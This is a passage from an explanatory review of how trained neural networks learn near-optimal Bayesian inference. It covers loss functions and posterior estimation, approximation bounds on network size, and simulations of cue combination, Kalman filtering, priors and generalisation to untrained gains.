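The optimal answer in each of these tasks depends on the posterior, but the training feedback contains only the true stimulus or class. This feedback can still be enough for a network to learn the optimal answer, because the output that minimizes average loss is the posterior mean for squared error and the posterior probability for cross-entropy.

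### The output with the lowest average loss

Consider all the trials on which one particular pattern of spikes $\mathbf r$ occurs. The true stimulus $s$ differs between these trials, and its distribution over them is the posterior, with some mean $m$ and variance $v$. If the network outputs $y$ whenever it receives this pattern, its average squared error is

$$\mathbb E\big[(y-s)^2\mid\mathbf r\big]=(y-m)^2+v .$$

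The variance $v$ does not depend on the network, so the loss is lowest when $y=m$. The tutorial *DL101 Neural Network Outputs and Loss Functions* (2025) reaches the same conclusion by setting the derivative to zero. The derivative here is $2(y-m)$, so the conflicting updates described earlier average to zero over the posterior only when the output is the posterior mean.

For two classes, let $q$ be the posterior probability of the first class and $p$ the network's output. The first class is correct on a fraction $q$ of the trials with this spike pattern, so the average cross-entropy and its derivative are

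$$L(p)=-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p),\qquad L'(p)=\frac{p-q}{p(1-p)} .$$

The derivative is negative when $p < q$ and positive when $p > q$, so the minimum is at $p = q$. In stimulus demixing, the network has one output for each of the four sources, and the argument applies to each output separately. Ideal training would therefore give the probability that each source is present, but not the probability of each of the 16 possible combinations.

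$L(p)$ exceeds its minimum by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the posterior and the output, which information loss also measures. Likewise, a network's expected squared error exceeds the optimal observer's by $(y-m)^2$. Lowering the expected loss therefore brings the network closer to the optimal observer, even though the training program never calculates the distance between them.

The posterior median, rather than the mean, minimizes the expected absolute error, $|y-s|$. A small increase in $y$ raises the error on trials where the stimulus is below $y$ and lowers it by the same amount on trials where the stimulus is above $y$. These effects balance when half of the posterior lies on each side of $y$. The median equals the mean for a Gaussian posterior, but the two differ near the edge of a stimulus range. In the earlier example of a single spike from a neuron that prefers 9, with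 stimuli limited to between −10 and 10, the posterior mean is 7.1 and the median is about 7.5. Orhan and Ma trained networks on the continuous tasks with absolute error and found that they again performed well compared with the posterior median.

They also trained classification networks with squared error, which treats the class label as 0 or 1. Given the input, the mean of this label is the posterior probability of the class labelled 1, so the target is the same as with cross-entropy. The two losses penalise deviations from this target differently. If the posterior is 0.8, an output of 0.99 adds 3.6 times as much expected loss as an output of 0.7 under squared error, but about 17 times as much under cross-entropy. A network too small to match the posterior everywhere would therefore make different errors under the two losses.

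### What the proofs assume and leave open

Researchers knew in the early 1990s that classifiers learn posterior probabilities, and they knew the main qualifications. In *Neural Network Classifiers Estimate Bayesian a Posteriori Probabilities*, Richard and Lippmann (1991) wrote that the accuracy of these estimates depends on the network's complexity, the amount of training data, and how well the data reflect the true likelihoods and priors. In *A Short Proof of the Posterior Probability Property of Classifier Neural Networks*, Rojas (1996) stressed that the network must have enough plasticity and be trained perfectly.

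The proofs assume that the output for each spike pattern can be chosen independently. A real network computes all its outputs with the same weights, so an update that improves its output for one pattern usually changes its outputs for others. Only a network with enough hidden units can come close to the best output for every pattern at once.

A network also does not see enough trials to average over each pattern separately. If two populations of 50 neurons fire about ten spikes each, most patterns occur only once even in a million trials. The network has to generalize across similar patterns, and the proofs do not establish how many examples this takes. They also assume that gradient descent finds the lowest loss, but it could settle on weights with a higher loss.

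Even with ideal training, the network learns the posterior for the conditions it was trained on. Richard and Lippmann point out that if class frequencies change, users can adjust a classifier's outputs without retraining. In causal inference, for example, if the network was trained with a causal prior of 0.5, multiplying the odds of a common cause by four has the same effect as changing that prior to 0.8. A network that outputs only a posterior mean doesn't allow this correction, because the effect of a new prior also depends on the width of the posterior.

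A change in gain at test time is harder to deal with. At a gain of 1.25, each of two populations like the one Quax and colleagues used would fire about 12 spikes on average. At a gain of 0.25, each would fire 12 or more spikes on only about one trial in 100,000. If a network trained only at 0.25, its training data would include almost no trials like the ordinary ones at 1.25, so its errors on such trials would barely affect its training loss.

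The loss depends only on the output, so it does not fully determine what the hidden layer encodes. A hidden unit whose output weight is zero could carry any information without affecting the loss. In the continuous tasks, the output need not include the posterior variance, so a network could answer optimally whether or not its hidden layer encodes a posterior. Kalburge and Lengyel argue that their networks performed well without encoding one.

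### How many hidden units are enough

Universal approximation theorems guarantee that a network with one hidden layer can come as close as desired to any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs, if it has enough units. They don't say how many that is. Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, gave a bound on the error for a network of a given size. If $f$ is the function to approximate (the posterior mean, for example) and the inputs lie within a distance $r$ of the origin, then some network $f_n$ with $n$ hidden units satisfies

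$$\mathbb E\big[(f-f_n)^2\big]\le\frac{(2rC_f)^2}{n},\qquad C_f=\int|\omega|\,|\hat f(\omega)|\,d\omega .$$

Here $\hat f$ is the Fourier transform of $f$, which describes $f$ as a sum of waves, and $\omega$ is the frequency and direction of a wave. The constant $C_f$ is large when $f$ oscillates a lot. The average can be taken over any distribution of inputs, so with the training distribution the left-hand side is the mean squared difference between the network and the optimal observer.

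Barron's result is for sigmoidal hidden units, whose output levels off at 0 in one direction and 1 in the other. It carries over to the rectified units in these networks, with twice as many units being enough, because two rectified units can replace one sigmoidal unit. Their difference, $[z]_+-[z-1]_+$, is 0 for negative $z$, rises to 1, and stays there.

Barron's result concerns the mean squared difference from the optimal answers, which was 0.41 in the earlier example of a network with a fractional RMSE of 5%. If that difference fell in proportion to $1/n$, doubling the number of hidden units would reduce it to about 0.2 and the fractional RMSE to about 2.5%.

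This rate requires hidden units with adjustable input weights. If the hidden units are fixed in advance and only their output weights can change, the worst-case squared error cannot fall faster than $n^{-2/d}$, where $d$ is the number of inputs. With 100 inputs, going from 200 to 2,000 units reduces the bound for adjustable units tenfold, but the bound for fixed units by only about 4.5%. Halving the bound for fixed units takes $2^{50}$ (about $10^{15}$) times as many units.

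The difference between fixed and adjustable units arises because the number of waves with the same frequency but different directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A fixed set of units can represent only some of these waves, and the target function may consist of others. Adjustable units can align with the directions that matter for the target.

The number of inputs can also affect the adjustable bound through $C_f$. For a Gaussian bump in $d$ dimensions, $C_f$ is at most $\sqrt d$. For a function that depends on the inputs only through a single weighted sum, $C_f$ does not grow with $d$. But for many functions that depend only on distance from the origin, $C_f$ grows exponentially with $d$, which leaves the $1/n$ rate of little practical use. Barron also noted that his result concerned the accuracy of the best network, and that no known algorithm provably found accurate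 networks in a reasonable time for this class of functions.

Barron (1994), in *Approximation and Estimation Bounds for Artificial Neural Networks*, added the error that comes from learning on a limited number of examples, $N$. The total squared error is then at most of order

$$\frac{C_f^2}{n}+\frac{nd}{N}\log N .$$

Adding hidden units reduces the first term but increases the second, because there are more weights to estimate. The best number of hidden units is of order $C_f\sqrt{N/(d\log N)}$, and with that number, quadrupling the number of examples roughly halves the bound. The result covers class labels as well as continuous targets. It assumes bounded inputs, but Poisson counts are unbounded, and it leaves the constants unspecified, so it cannot be used to predict the fractional RMSE of a particular network.

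*Bayesian decision theory on three layered neural networks* (Ito and Srinivasan, 2001) suggests another reason why small networks might be enough for classification. It shows that a small hidden layer can approximate the posterior if the log ratio of the class probabilities is a low-degree polynomial. In the categorisation task, this log ratio is quadratic in the measured orientation if the noise is constant. When gain varies, however, the noise variance appears in the denominators and inside a logarithm, so the result does not apply directly.

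### Networks with random input weights

To test how much it matters to train the input weights, Orhan and Ma set the input-to-hidden weights and the hidden biases at random and trained only the weights and biases of the output units. With the same computational resources, these networks did substantially worse than fully trained ones. In cue combination their fractional RMSE was over 100%, meaning that their RMSE was more than twice the optimal observer's.

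They explain this by Barron's result for fixed units. The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because that result describes the hardest functions in a broad class, and cue combination may not be one of them. Randomness itself is not the obstacle, since Barron's proof of the $1/n$ rate draws hidden units at random from a distribution that suits the target function. The random network in the 2015 conference abstract also did well at coordinate transformation, though it was trained on probabilistic targets.

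The sizes of the random weights and biases may have contributed to the poor result in cue combination. The input weights had a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/(n+d)}$, which is 0.08 for 200 hidden units and 100 inputs, and the biases had a standard deviation of 0.1. For the ten spikes in the earlier cue combination example, a hidden unit's weighted sum would typically have a magnitude of about 0.4, four times that of its bias. Doubling all the spike counts would then nearly double the activity of most active hidden units. Apart from a constant, the network's estimate would also nearly double, whereas the optimal estimate away from the edges would stay the same. Larger random biases might have worked better.

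### Network size as the input grows

Orhan and Ma also measured how large a fully trained network has to be. For each task and each number of input neurons, they looked for the smallest hidden layer that brought the fractional RMSE or information loss down to 10%, or 15% for visual search. They then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of this size against the logarithm of the number of inputs. A slope of 1 would mean that the hidden layer has to grow in proportion to the input. The slopes in Orhan and Ma were all well below that:

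| Task | Slope | 95% confidence interval | Hidden units needed for ten times the inputs |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Coordinate transformation | 0.56 | 0.43 to 0.70 | 3.6 times as many |
| Stimulus demixing | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.54 | 2.2 times as many |
| Cue combination | 0.25 | 0.12 to 0.37 | 1.8 times as many |
| Kalman filtering | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.30 | 1.6 times as many |
| Causal inference | 0.18 | 0.14 to 0.22 | 1.5 times as many |
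| Categorisation | −0.03 | −0.08 to 0.01 | About the same |
| Visual search | −0.13 | −0.30 to 0.04 | About the same |

Coordinate transformation is the worst case, and even there ten times as many inputs require fewer than four times as many hidden units, with a confidence interval of 2.7 to 5 times. The two negative slopes are compatible with zero, so they are not evidence that larger inputs need smaller hidden layers.

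In most hand-designed networks, the number of units grows quadratically with the number of inputs, so ten times the inputs would need a hundred times the units. Cue combination was the exception, with linear growth. The advantage of trained networks is smaller if size is measured in connections. Every trained hidden unit receives all the inputs, so in coordinate transformation the number of input connections grows about 36-fold. In a hand-designed network where each unit multiplies two inputs, each unit has only two input connections, so the number of connections grows a hundredfold.

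The 10% criterion is also fairly lenient. A network with a fractional RMSE of 10% can give answers that typically differ from the optimal ones by 46% of the optimal observer's error. A stricter criterion would require larger networks and might change the slopes.

Orhan and Ma attribute the slow growth to the smoothness of the tasks, citing Barron for the claim that the optimal number of hidden units is proportional to $C_f/\sqrt d$. For a Gaussian function, this number would be roughly constant. But the formula gives the best size for a fixed number of training examples, whereas the experiment measured the smallest size that reaches a fixed accuracy. For a fixed accuracy, Barron's $1/n$ bound allows the size to grow with $C_f^2$, which for a Gaussian can be proportional to $d$. The measured slopes are all below 1, which is consistent with this bound, but the bound does not predict their values.

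Their other, more direct explanation is that most of the optimal rules depend smoothly on just a few weighted sums of the inputs, even though the inputs have many dimensions. The formula for cue combination uses two sums, the total spike count and the total weighted by preferred stimulus. Coordinate transformation and causal inference need four, and visual search with four items needs eight. Adding neurons to a population does not change these numbers, so if this were the only factor, every slope should be close to zero. One possible reason the slopes are positive is that adding neurons also adds spikes, unless the gain falls to compensate. The extra spikes reduce the optimal observer's error, which makes a margin of 10% harder to reach.

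### The objection that the result was unsurprising

In Nature Communications' *Peer Review File*, one reviewer of Orhan and Ma's paper called its theoretical contribution relatively incremental and wrote that it "wouldn't come as a surprise to most researchers working with neural networks", adding that similar results were already known for classification. Another reviewer considered the approach innovative and the contribution important.

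In the published paper, Orhan and Ma concede that, given universal approximation, it is not surprising that their networks can approximate the posterior mean with enough hidden units and training data. But they argue that the approximation guarantees do not predict success with small networks and relatively few examples, or generalisation beyond the training conditions. In their reply to the reviewer, they add that the results are robust across architectures and loss functions, and that a network's learning curve is similar to a monkey's.

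The reviewer's point is strongest for large networks with ample training at the same gains used in the test, where a near-optimal score mainly confirms that gradient descent worked. The reply is right that the loss-function proofs give no network size or number of examples, but Barron's work gives some reason to expect small networks to succeed on smooth functions. Barron's work also narrows the claim, because Orhan and Ma say the small networks' success depends on the tasks being smooth and low-dimensional, and tasks without those properties could require much larger networks. The proofs and Barron's bounds don't cover gains outside the training range, so the reply's claim about those gains depends entirely on experiments.

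## Simulations in which networks were trained on the tasks

In their main experiment, Orhan and Ma trained a separate network for each of the seven main tasks and compared its outputs with the exact Bayesian answers. In full-gain training, the trials include every gain or combination of gains used in the test, so a good score is not evidence that the network would perform well under new conditions.

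### Scores under full-gain training

| Task | Input neurons | Gains in training and testing | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue combination | 2 × 50 | All 25 pairs from 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 and 1.25 | Squared error |
| Coordinate transformation | 2 × 50 | The same 25 pairs | Squared error |
| Kalman filtering | 50 | Any value from 0.3 to 3, new at each step | Squared error |
| Categorisation | 50 | Six values from 0.148 to 1.6 | Cross-entropy |
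| Causal inference | 2 × 50 | All 25 pairs from 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5 | Cross-entropy |
| Stimulus demixing | 4 × 10 | Source concentrations from 2 to 9 | Cross-entropy |
| Visual search | 4 × 20 | 0.5 or 3, independently for each item | Cross-entropy |

Each network had 200 hidden units. Orhan and Ma used smaller input populations for demixing and visual search to compare the results with those of earlier hand-designed networks. They trained the networks with Adam, a version of gradient descent that sets the step size separately for each weight. Each update used 100 trials in most tasks, 10 in categorisation and 500 in visual search. They ran every simulation ten times and reported the average and its standard error, so the results don't depend on a single set of starting weights.

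The trained networks performed close to the optimal observer in all seven tasks. The paper plots the scores as bars without giving their values, but the 10% and 15% thresholds in its analysis of network size give a rough idea of them. An earlier draft reported that performance usually stopped improving once networks had some tens of hidden units, so 200 is probably more than most of these tasks need.

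For cue combination and coordinate transformation, the paper's supplement plots the network's estimates against the optimal ones for each of the 25 gain pairs, because a good average could hide poor performance at particular gains. In cue combination, the network did well at every gain pair.

The earlier draft also used gains from 5 to 25 in these two tasks, twenty times those in the final version. At those higher gains, a population like the one Quax and colleagues used would fire roughly 50 to 240 spikes per trial, compared with 2 to 12 at the final gains. The final version is a harder test because, with so few spikes, the posterior often reaches the edge of the stimulus range.

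### What the equal-reliability comparison adds

A network can score well on a task without taking reliability into account if reliability makes little difference to the best answer. Comparing the equal-reliability model with the optimal observer shows how much difference it makes. A near-optimal score is little evidence that a network adjusts to reliability when the model does almost as well as the optimal observer, but if the model does much worse, a near-optimal network must be adjusting in some way.

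How much worse the equal-reliability model does depends on the range of gains. Suppose both cues come from populations like the one Quax and colleagues used, with 9.7 spikes on average at a gain of 1, and each population always fires exactly its mean number of spikes. When one gain is five times the other, the model's fractional RMSE is 34%. Over all 25 gain pairs, it is only about 9%, because the two gains are often similar.

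Because of Poisson variation, two populations with the same low gain can easily fire 1 spike and 4 spikes on the same trial, and the optimal observer then weights them by those counts. On trials where both populations fire at least once, this variation raises the model's fractional RMSE to about 16%.

On about 4% of trials, at least one population is silent. The best estimate from a silent population alone is the centre of the stimulus range, and the equal-reliability model gives this estimate as much weight as the one from the other cue. For stimuli between −10 and 10, the centre is 0, so if the other cue gives an estimate of 8, the model's estimate is 4. With this range, these trials raise the overall figure to roughly 25%, ignoring edge effects. A network within 10% of the optimum would therefore do clearly better than equal weighting.

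Ignoring reliability can hurt performance much more in classification, because information loss also reflects errors in the degree of certainty. In the earlier causal inference example, measurements of 0 and 4 gave a probability of a common cause of 0.12 with precise inputs and 0.59 with noisy ones. A model that assumes one common reliability must give the same probability in both cases. If the two cases are equally frequent, the best single probability is the average, 0.355. The model then loses 0.19 of the 0.25 bits per trial that the inputs carry on such trials, an information loss of about 75%.

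Orhan and Ma found that the equal-reliability models performed much worse than the optimal observer, and concluded that near-optimal performance requires taking reliability into account. The classification models used the most favourable common reliability, so a poor choice of that value can't explain their worse performance.

In coordinate transformation, equal weighting is already optimal, but a near-optimal score still indicates that the network can separate the stimulus from the gain, which it must do to estimate each position. A readout that only took a weighted sum of the spikes could not do this. If its average answer were correct for a stimulus of 4 at a gain of 0.75, then for the same stimulus it would average 1.3 at a gain of 0.25 and 6.7 at a gain of 1.25.

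The equal-reliability model already marginalises over the unknown gain, which Orhan and Ma point out is itself a probabilistic computation. The model is therefore a fairly sophisticated alternative to the optimal observer, and the gap between them measures only the benefit of weighting the inputs correctly.

For the classification tasks, Orhan and Ma also plotted the information loss of hand-designed networks from earlier papers. The value for visual search is a lower limit, because the earlier researchers had not managed to build a single network that solved the whole task. Ma and colleagues reported that their search network matched human performance. Because people make errors, a network can match their performance without matching the posterior on each trial, and can still lose some of the information in its input.

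### When contrast does more than multiply the responses

In the main simulations, lower reliability scales down all the mean responses by the same factor. Orhan and Ma also trained networks on cue combination with two other kinds of input, based on recordings from motion-sensitive cells.

One of these is for motion direction. Experimenters often use clouds of moving dots in which only a certain fraction, the coherence, move in the same direction. In the model, coherence $c$ affects the mean responses as follows:

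$$f_i(s,c)=c\,f_i(s)+(1-c)\,\beta .$$

Orhan and Ma chose the baseline $\beta$ so that the population's mean response was the same at every coherence. The total spike count therefore does not indicate reliability, which must be inferred from how tightly the spikes cluster around one direction.

Suppose a population of 50 neurons fires 9.7 spikes on average. At a coherence of 1, all the spikes come from the bump around the stimulus. At a coherence of 0.25, only about 2.4 come from the bump, and the other 7.3 are spread evenly over the population. If the stimulus is 8 and the preferred stimuli are centred on zero, the average preferred stimulus of the spikes is about 2 at this lower coherence. Both parts of the simple Gaussian formula fail here, because the average is biased and the spike count no longer indicates its precision.

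In the other case, speed, contrast changes both how strongly a cell responds and which speed it prefers. In the tuning formula Orhan and Ma used, a cell that prefers a speed of 3.3 at full contrast prefers 1.4 at a contrast of 0.05. The same spikes can therefore indicate different speeds at different contrasts, so a good estimate has to account for contrast.

The networks were near-optimal with both kinds of input. This is an advantage over the original probabilistic population codes, in which adding up spikes is optimal only if contrast multiplies the responses. Trained networks don't depend on that assumption because training adapts the weights to whatever relation between contrast and spikes the examples contain. Orhan and Ma tested this only in cue combination, so it is less certain for the other tasks.

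### Recurrent networks

Orhan and Ma trained the Kalman filtering network by backpropagation through time, which treats successive time steps as layers of one deep network and traces each error back through earlier steps.

A network could take two shortcuts in this task. It could use only the current spikes. For a population with 9.7 spikes at a gain of 1 and $\sigma_f^2=10$, the best such rule has an RMSE about 20% above the optimum if the counts stay at their means. The network could instead remember the last estimate but always give the prediction and the new spikes equal weight, as in the equal-reliability model. The RMSE is then about 10% above the optimum. A network that does much better than both shortcuts needs memory and some way of adjusting the weight from step to step.

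Orhan and Ma conclude that the network's recurrent activity must carry information about the uncertainty left over from previous steps, because the right weight depends partly on that uncertainty. A near-optimal score supports this conclusion only to the extent that it excludes rules that track uncertainty crudely or not at all, and the 10% gap for equal weighting is a fairly narrow margin for excluding them.

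The simulations also included recurrent networks that followed Dale's law, which made them closer to the brain in one respect. According to this law, a neuron either excites all the cells it connects to or inhibits all of them. An ordinary artificial unit can do both, because its outgoing weights can have either sign. The networks that followed Dale's law had four excitatory units for every inhibitory one in both the input and the recurrent populations.

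These excitatory-inhibitory networks received their input over 10 time steps and answered at the last one. The input carried the same total information as in the feedforward simulations, because each neuron's Poisson spike count had a tenth of the original mean at each step, and ten such counts add up to a count with the original distribution. For a stimulus that stays still, the optimal answer depends only on these summed counts. A population that fired about 10 spikes in the feedforward simulations fires about one per step here, and none on 37% of the steps, so the network has to accumulate evidence over time.

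The excitatory-inhibitory networks did slightly worse than the feedforward ones, but Orhan and Ma report no significant loss of performance. This suggests that near-optimal answers don't require mixed-sign connections. The units still had continuous activity rather than spikes, and the training still used backpropagation, whose standard form most neuroscientists consider unrealistic for the brain.

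### The 2025 replication

In 2025, Kalburge and Lengyel trained new networks on cue combination, coordinate transformation and Kalman filtering, and the networks' outputs were again near-optimal in all three tasks. For the first two tasks, they closely followed Orhan and Ma's design, with two populations of 50 Poisson neurons, the same five gains and 200 hidden units. A failure to reproduce the behaviour therefore doesn't explain why they disagree with Orhan and Ma about what the hidden units represent.

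Reducing the hidden layer in steps from 200 units to 6 made performance in cue combination considerably worse, even though four numbers are enough to summarise the input for this task (a spike count and a weighted sum for each population). A network of rectified units needs more than four of them because each unit adds only one bend to the function the network computes.

Their filtering task differed more from the original. At each of 40 steps, the input was a single number, the stimulus plus Gaussian noise, instead of a set of Poisson spike counts. The stimulus at each step was three quarters of its previous value plus a random term with variance 0.5. The variance of the input noise was fixed within each trial at one of five values from 0.25 to 1.25.

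The network for this task had 13 gated recurrent units, whose adjustable gates control how much of their previous activity they keep. Kalburge and Lengyel chose this number because the last 13 measurements are enough for an almost perfect estimate.

Unlike a population response with Poisson spikes, a single Gaussian measurement does not indicate how reliable it is, because a value of 3 could come from either small or large noise. The optimal observer has to infer the noise level from how much the measurements fluctuate over the trial. The benchmark therefore averages over all five noise levels, weighting each by its probability given the measurements so far.

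Near-optimal outputs in this version are weak evidence that a network adjusts for reliability. If the noise level were known, the best long-run weight on a new measurement would be 0.71 at the lowest noise and 0.38 at the highest. But a filter that always used a weight of 0.48 would have an overall RMSE less than 3% above that of a filter given the noise level on every trial. The benchmark isn't given the noise level, so its advantage over the fixed filter is even smaller. The Poisson version, where the gain can change tenfold between steps, is a better test.

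### Changing the prior as well as the contrast

Orhan and Ma varied the reliability of the input but kept the prior fixed in each task. Quax and colleagues varied both, using five priors and six contrasts in each of two tasks. In these experiments, the prior affected training only by determining how often each stimulus or class appeared, and was never an input to the network.

In their classification task, the two classes have means of −5 and 5 and the same variance of 25. The first class has a prior probability $\pi$ of 0.25, 0.33, 0.5, 0.67 or 0.75. With $x$ and $v$ again standing for the mean and variance that the spikes alone would give, the logarithm of the posterior odds for the first class is

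$$d=-\frac{10\,x}{25+v}+\log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

For example, at the highest contrast a measurement of 2 is closer to the second class, and with equal priors the probability of the first class is 0.31. If the first class is three times as common as the second, this probability rises to 0.58 and the best choice becomes the first class.

The networks' output probabilities matched the optimal posterior for all five priors, and did not match the posterior that an observer with a flat prior would compute. Like the optimal observer, the networks were more accurate on the common class than on the rare one. With a prior of 0.75 and the highest contrast, an optimal observer is right about 94% of the time on the common class but only 67% of the time on the rare one. With equal priors, it is right 84% of the time on both. Using the unequal prior therefore lowers accuracy on rare stimuli but raises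 overall accuracy from 84% to 87%.

This task is a good test of whether a network uses the prior, but a poor test of whether it accounts for reliability. Contrasts from 0.5 to 4 give noise variances from about 2.1 down to 0.26, which are small compared with the class variance of 25. With a prior of 0.75, the optimal boundary is at 2.97 at the lowest contrast and 2.78 at the highest, so a network that ignored contrast would classify nearly as well as one that used it. Quax and colleagues note that the boundary is linear and relatively easy to learn.

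Their estimation task has a stronger interaction between contrast and the prior. With a prior of variance $\sigma_s^2$ centred on zero, and $\sigma_f^2=10$, the earlier formula for the posterior mean simplifies to

$$\hat s=\frac{R}{R+k}\,x,\qquad k=\frac{10}{\sigma_s^2}.$$

The prior has the same effect as $k$ extra spikes from neurons that prefer zero, where $k$ is 2 for the narrowest prior (variance 5) and 0.1 for the widest (variance 100).

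At the highest contrast, 3.2, the population fires about 31 spikes. If their average is 6, the estimate with the narrowest prior is $6\times31/33=5.6$. At the lowest contrast, 0.30, the population fires about 3 spikes, and the same average gives an estimate of $6\times3/5=3.6$, which is much closer to the prior mean. With the widest prior, the two estimates are 5.98 and 5.81, almost the same as the raw average.

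The trained networks' estimates moved towards zero, most strongly with the narrowest prior, and the size of the shift matched the optimal prediction. A rule that ignored the prior fitted well only for wide priors. Errors were smallest for the most common stimuli, as expected when an observer relies partly on the prior.

Quax and colleagues tested the networks on stimuli between −10 and 10, well away from the outermost preferred stimuli at ±20, where the formula for the optimal estimate becomes inaccurate. With the narrowest prior, however, only about 0.3% of the training stimuli were more than 6.7 from zero, while a third of the test range is that far out. The match at the extremes therefore partly tests generalisation to rare stimuli.

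In the classification task, the result held for different learning rates and network sizes, for squared error, and for two other kinds of hidden unit. Sigmoid units made the task harder to learn. Quax and colleagues show the match in plots rather than with fractional RMSE or information loss, so it is hard to tell how close the match is.

The loss-function proofs already implied that ideal training would produce this result. Quax and colleagues added evidence that a network with 200 hidden units can come close to it after a million trials. They also examined what changes inside the network when the prior changes.

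### How the networks stored the prior

For the classification task, Quax and colleagues divided the hidden units into two groups by which class their output weights favoured. Units that favoured the more common class developed higher biases on average, so they tended to need less input to become active. The mean input and output weights did not change detectably with the prior.

This fits the formula for $d$, in which the prior only adds a constant, as a bias does whatever the spikes are. But the architecture may have encouraged this solution. Quax and colleagues list biases for the hidden units but not for the output units, where a single bias could have supplied the constant directly. A network with output biases might have stored more of the prior in them.

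At higher contrast, fewer hidden units were active, although the average activity of the population rose. When a class was more common, more units responded to its stimuli, and the average activity also rose. Greater certainty therefore reduced the number of active units when it came from the input, but increased it when it came from the prior. Quax and colleagues suggest that the hidden units act as templates, so that a noisy input partly matches many of them, while a clear input matches some well and others not at all.

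In the estimation task, narrower priors reduced both the number of active units and the average activity. The hidden units' tuning curves also became narrower and more concentrated near the common stimuli. Their steepest slopes gathered at the most common stimulus, and their peaks on either side of it. This makes sense because a small change in the stimulus changes a unit's response most where the slope is steepest, and hardly at all at the peak. One popular theory predicts instead that the peaks gather at the most common stimulus. Units whose steepest slope was within one standard deviation of the prior mean had higher biases than the others.

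These opposite effects on activity could help explain why experiments disagree about whether the brain responds more or less strongly to expected stimuli. According to Quax and colleagues, the answer depends on the task and on which neurons the experimenters record. This is a prediction from the model, and the simulations cannot establish that it holds in the brain.

### A prior that depends on a cue

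In everyday life, expectations can change faster than connections between neurons can. Quax and colleagues therefore trained a single network on a version of the classification task in which a cue on each trial indicated whether the first class had a probability of 0.25 or 0.75. The cue could change each hidden unit in two ways:

$$h=\big[g_{\text{cue}}\,(\mathbf w^{\mathsf T}\mathbf r+b+b_{\text{cue}})\big]_+ .$$

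Training adjusted both the extra bias $b_{\text{cue}}$ and the gain $g_{\text{cue}}$, which multiplies the unit's whole input. This gain is inside the network and is separate from the gain of the input population.

The network's probabilities matched the optimal posterior under both cues. When the cue made a class more likely, units that favoured that class received a higher bias and a higher gain. To find out which mattered more, Quax and colleagues turned off the cue's effect on bias and gain one at a time. The difference in accuracy between the common and rare classes shrank only slightly without the change in gain, but almost disappeared without the change in bias.

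Turning off part of a trained network shows what that network relied on, but not what another could have learned. A network trained with a cue that could change only the gain might have learned to do the task with gain alone. The result does show that the network relied mainly on the bias when the cue could change both, which again agrees with the constant term in the formula.

Quax and colleagues show results for a single trained network in each task, though they report no qualitative differences when they trained several. Their tests for differences in bias and gain compare hidden units within a network. The very small p-values in the cue experiment therefore show that the difference between groups of units was consistent in that network, but they don't measure how much the size of the difference would vary between networks. Orhan and Ma's ten runs per task give better evidence about variation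 between networks, but only for output accuracy and only with fixed priors.

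## Tests at gains and contrasts the network was not trained on

In full-gain training, a network is trained on every gain that will appear in the test, so it could do well by learning a separate response for each gain. A network that estimates the reliability of its inputs from the spikes, and uses that estimate correctly, should also do well at gains it was not trained on.

### Bayesian transfer

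Maloney and Mamassian (2009), in *Bayesian decision theory as a model of human visual perception*, argued that near-ideal performance is a necessary but weak criterion for calling perception Bayesian. They described a process that combines cues almost optimally but bears little resemblance to Bayesian decision theory. They proposed transfer criteria as stronger tests. A Bayesian observer knows the likelihood, the prior and the loss function separately, so it can replace one and keep the others. It should therefore be able to perform a familiar task in a new environment without relearning it.

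Orhan and Ma call their test a limited form of Bayesian transfer because a new gain changes the likelihood but not the prior or the loss function.

Lippl, Gerraty and colleagues (2024), in *Source Invariance and Probabilistic Transfer*, explain why transfer would be useful to an animal. An animal with only a heuristic for uncertainty would have to learn each new task at every level of uncertainty, whereas an animal that used probabilities could learn the task at a few levels and work out the rest. They also point out that any flexible enough learning algorithm can produce optimal outputs on a single task, so if optimal behaviour were the definition, every sufficiently expressive network would count as probabilistic. They cite Orhan and Ma's networks on this point.

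Lippl and colleagues don't accept every successful transfer as evidence that a system represents probabilities. In cue combination with Gaussian noise, the best estimate is the peak of the posterior. A system can find that peak by minimising a sum of penalties, one for each cue, without representing probabilities. Lippl and colleagues prefer tasks in which the observer has to average over a distribution. Suppose a system learns to report the square of a quantity when it is nearly certain of the quantity. If its uncertainty later grows to a standard deviation of $\sigma$ around a mean of $\mu$, the best report under squared error is $\mu^2+\sigma^2$. If the system added the right $\sigma^2$ without further training, that would be hard to explain unless it represented probabilities.

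### Training at the extremes

For restricted-gain training in most tasks, Orhan and Ma used only the lowest and highest gains and gave all inputs on a trial the same gain. They then tested the networks on the full range.

| Task | Restricted training | New in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Cue combination and coordinate transformation | (0.25, 0.25) and (1.25, 1.25) | 23 of the 25 gain pairs, 20 of them unequal |
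| Causal inference | (0.5, 0.5) and (2.5, 2.5) | 23 of the 25 gain pairs, 20 of them unequal |
| Kalman filtering | 0.3 or 3 at each step | Every gain in between |
| Visual search | All four items at 0.5, or all at 3 | 14 of the 16 patterns, all of them mixtures of the two gains |
| Stimulus demixing | All sources at concentration 2, or all at 9 | Concentrations in between, and sources that differ in concentration |
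| Categorisation | 1.68 only | All six test gains, every one of them lower |

Orhan and Ma report that the networks generalised well beyond the training conditions in all of these tasks. This result is much more impressive in some tasks than in others.

In cue combination, the restricted condition still trains the network on many pairs of cues with unequal reliability, because two populations with the same low gain often fire different numbers of spikes. With populations like the one Quax and colleagues used, both at a gain of 0.25, one fires at least twice as many spikes as the other on about 43% of trials, excluding trials on which either is silent. However, the restricted condition includes very few trials on which one cue has many spikes and the other has few. At gains of 0.25 and 1.25, the weaker cue has at most 2 spikes and the stronger at least 12 on nearly a third of trials. Such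 an imbalance occurs on only about one restricted training trial in 4,000.

The training data for the Kalman filtering task have a similar gap. Counts from 9 to 17 make up about a third of the test steps but under 1% of the training steps, so the network has to interpolate in the middle of the range.

Demixing is unusual because concentration is one of the unknowns that the observer averages over. In training, four sources, all at 2 or all at 9, can produce only 31 different odorant mixtures before noise. An ideal learner could therefore treat any mixture that needs a concentration of 5 as nearly impossible, and it would then do badly in the test, where such concentrations are common. To generalise well on this task, the network must not learn the training distribution too exactly.

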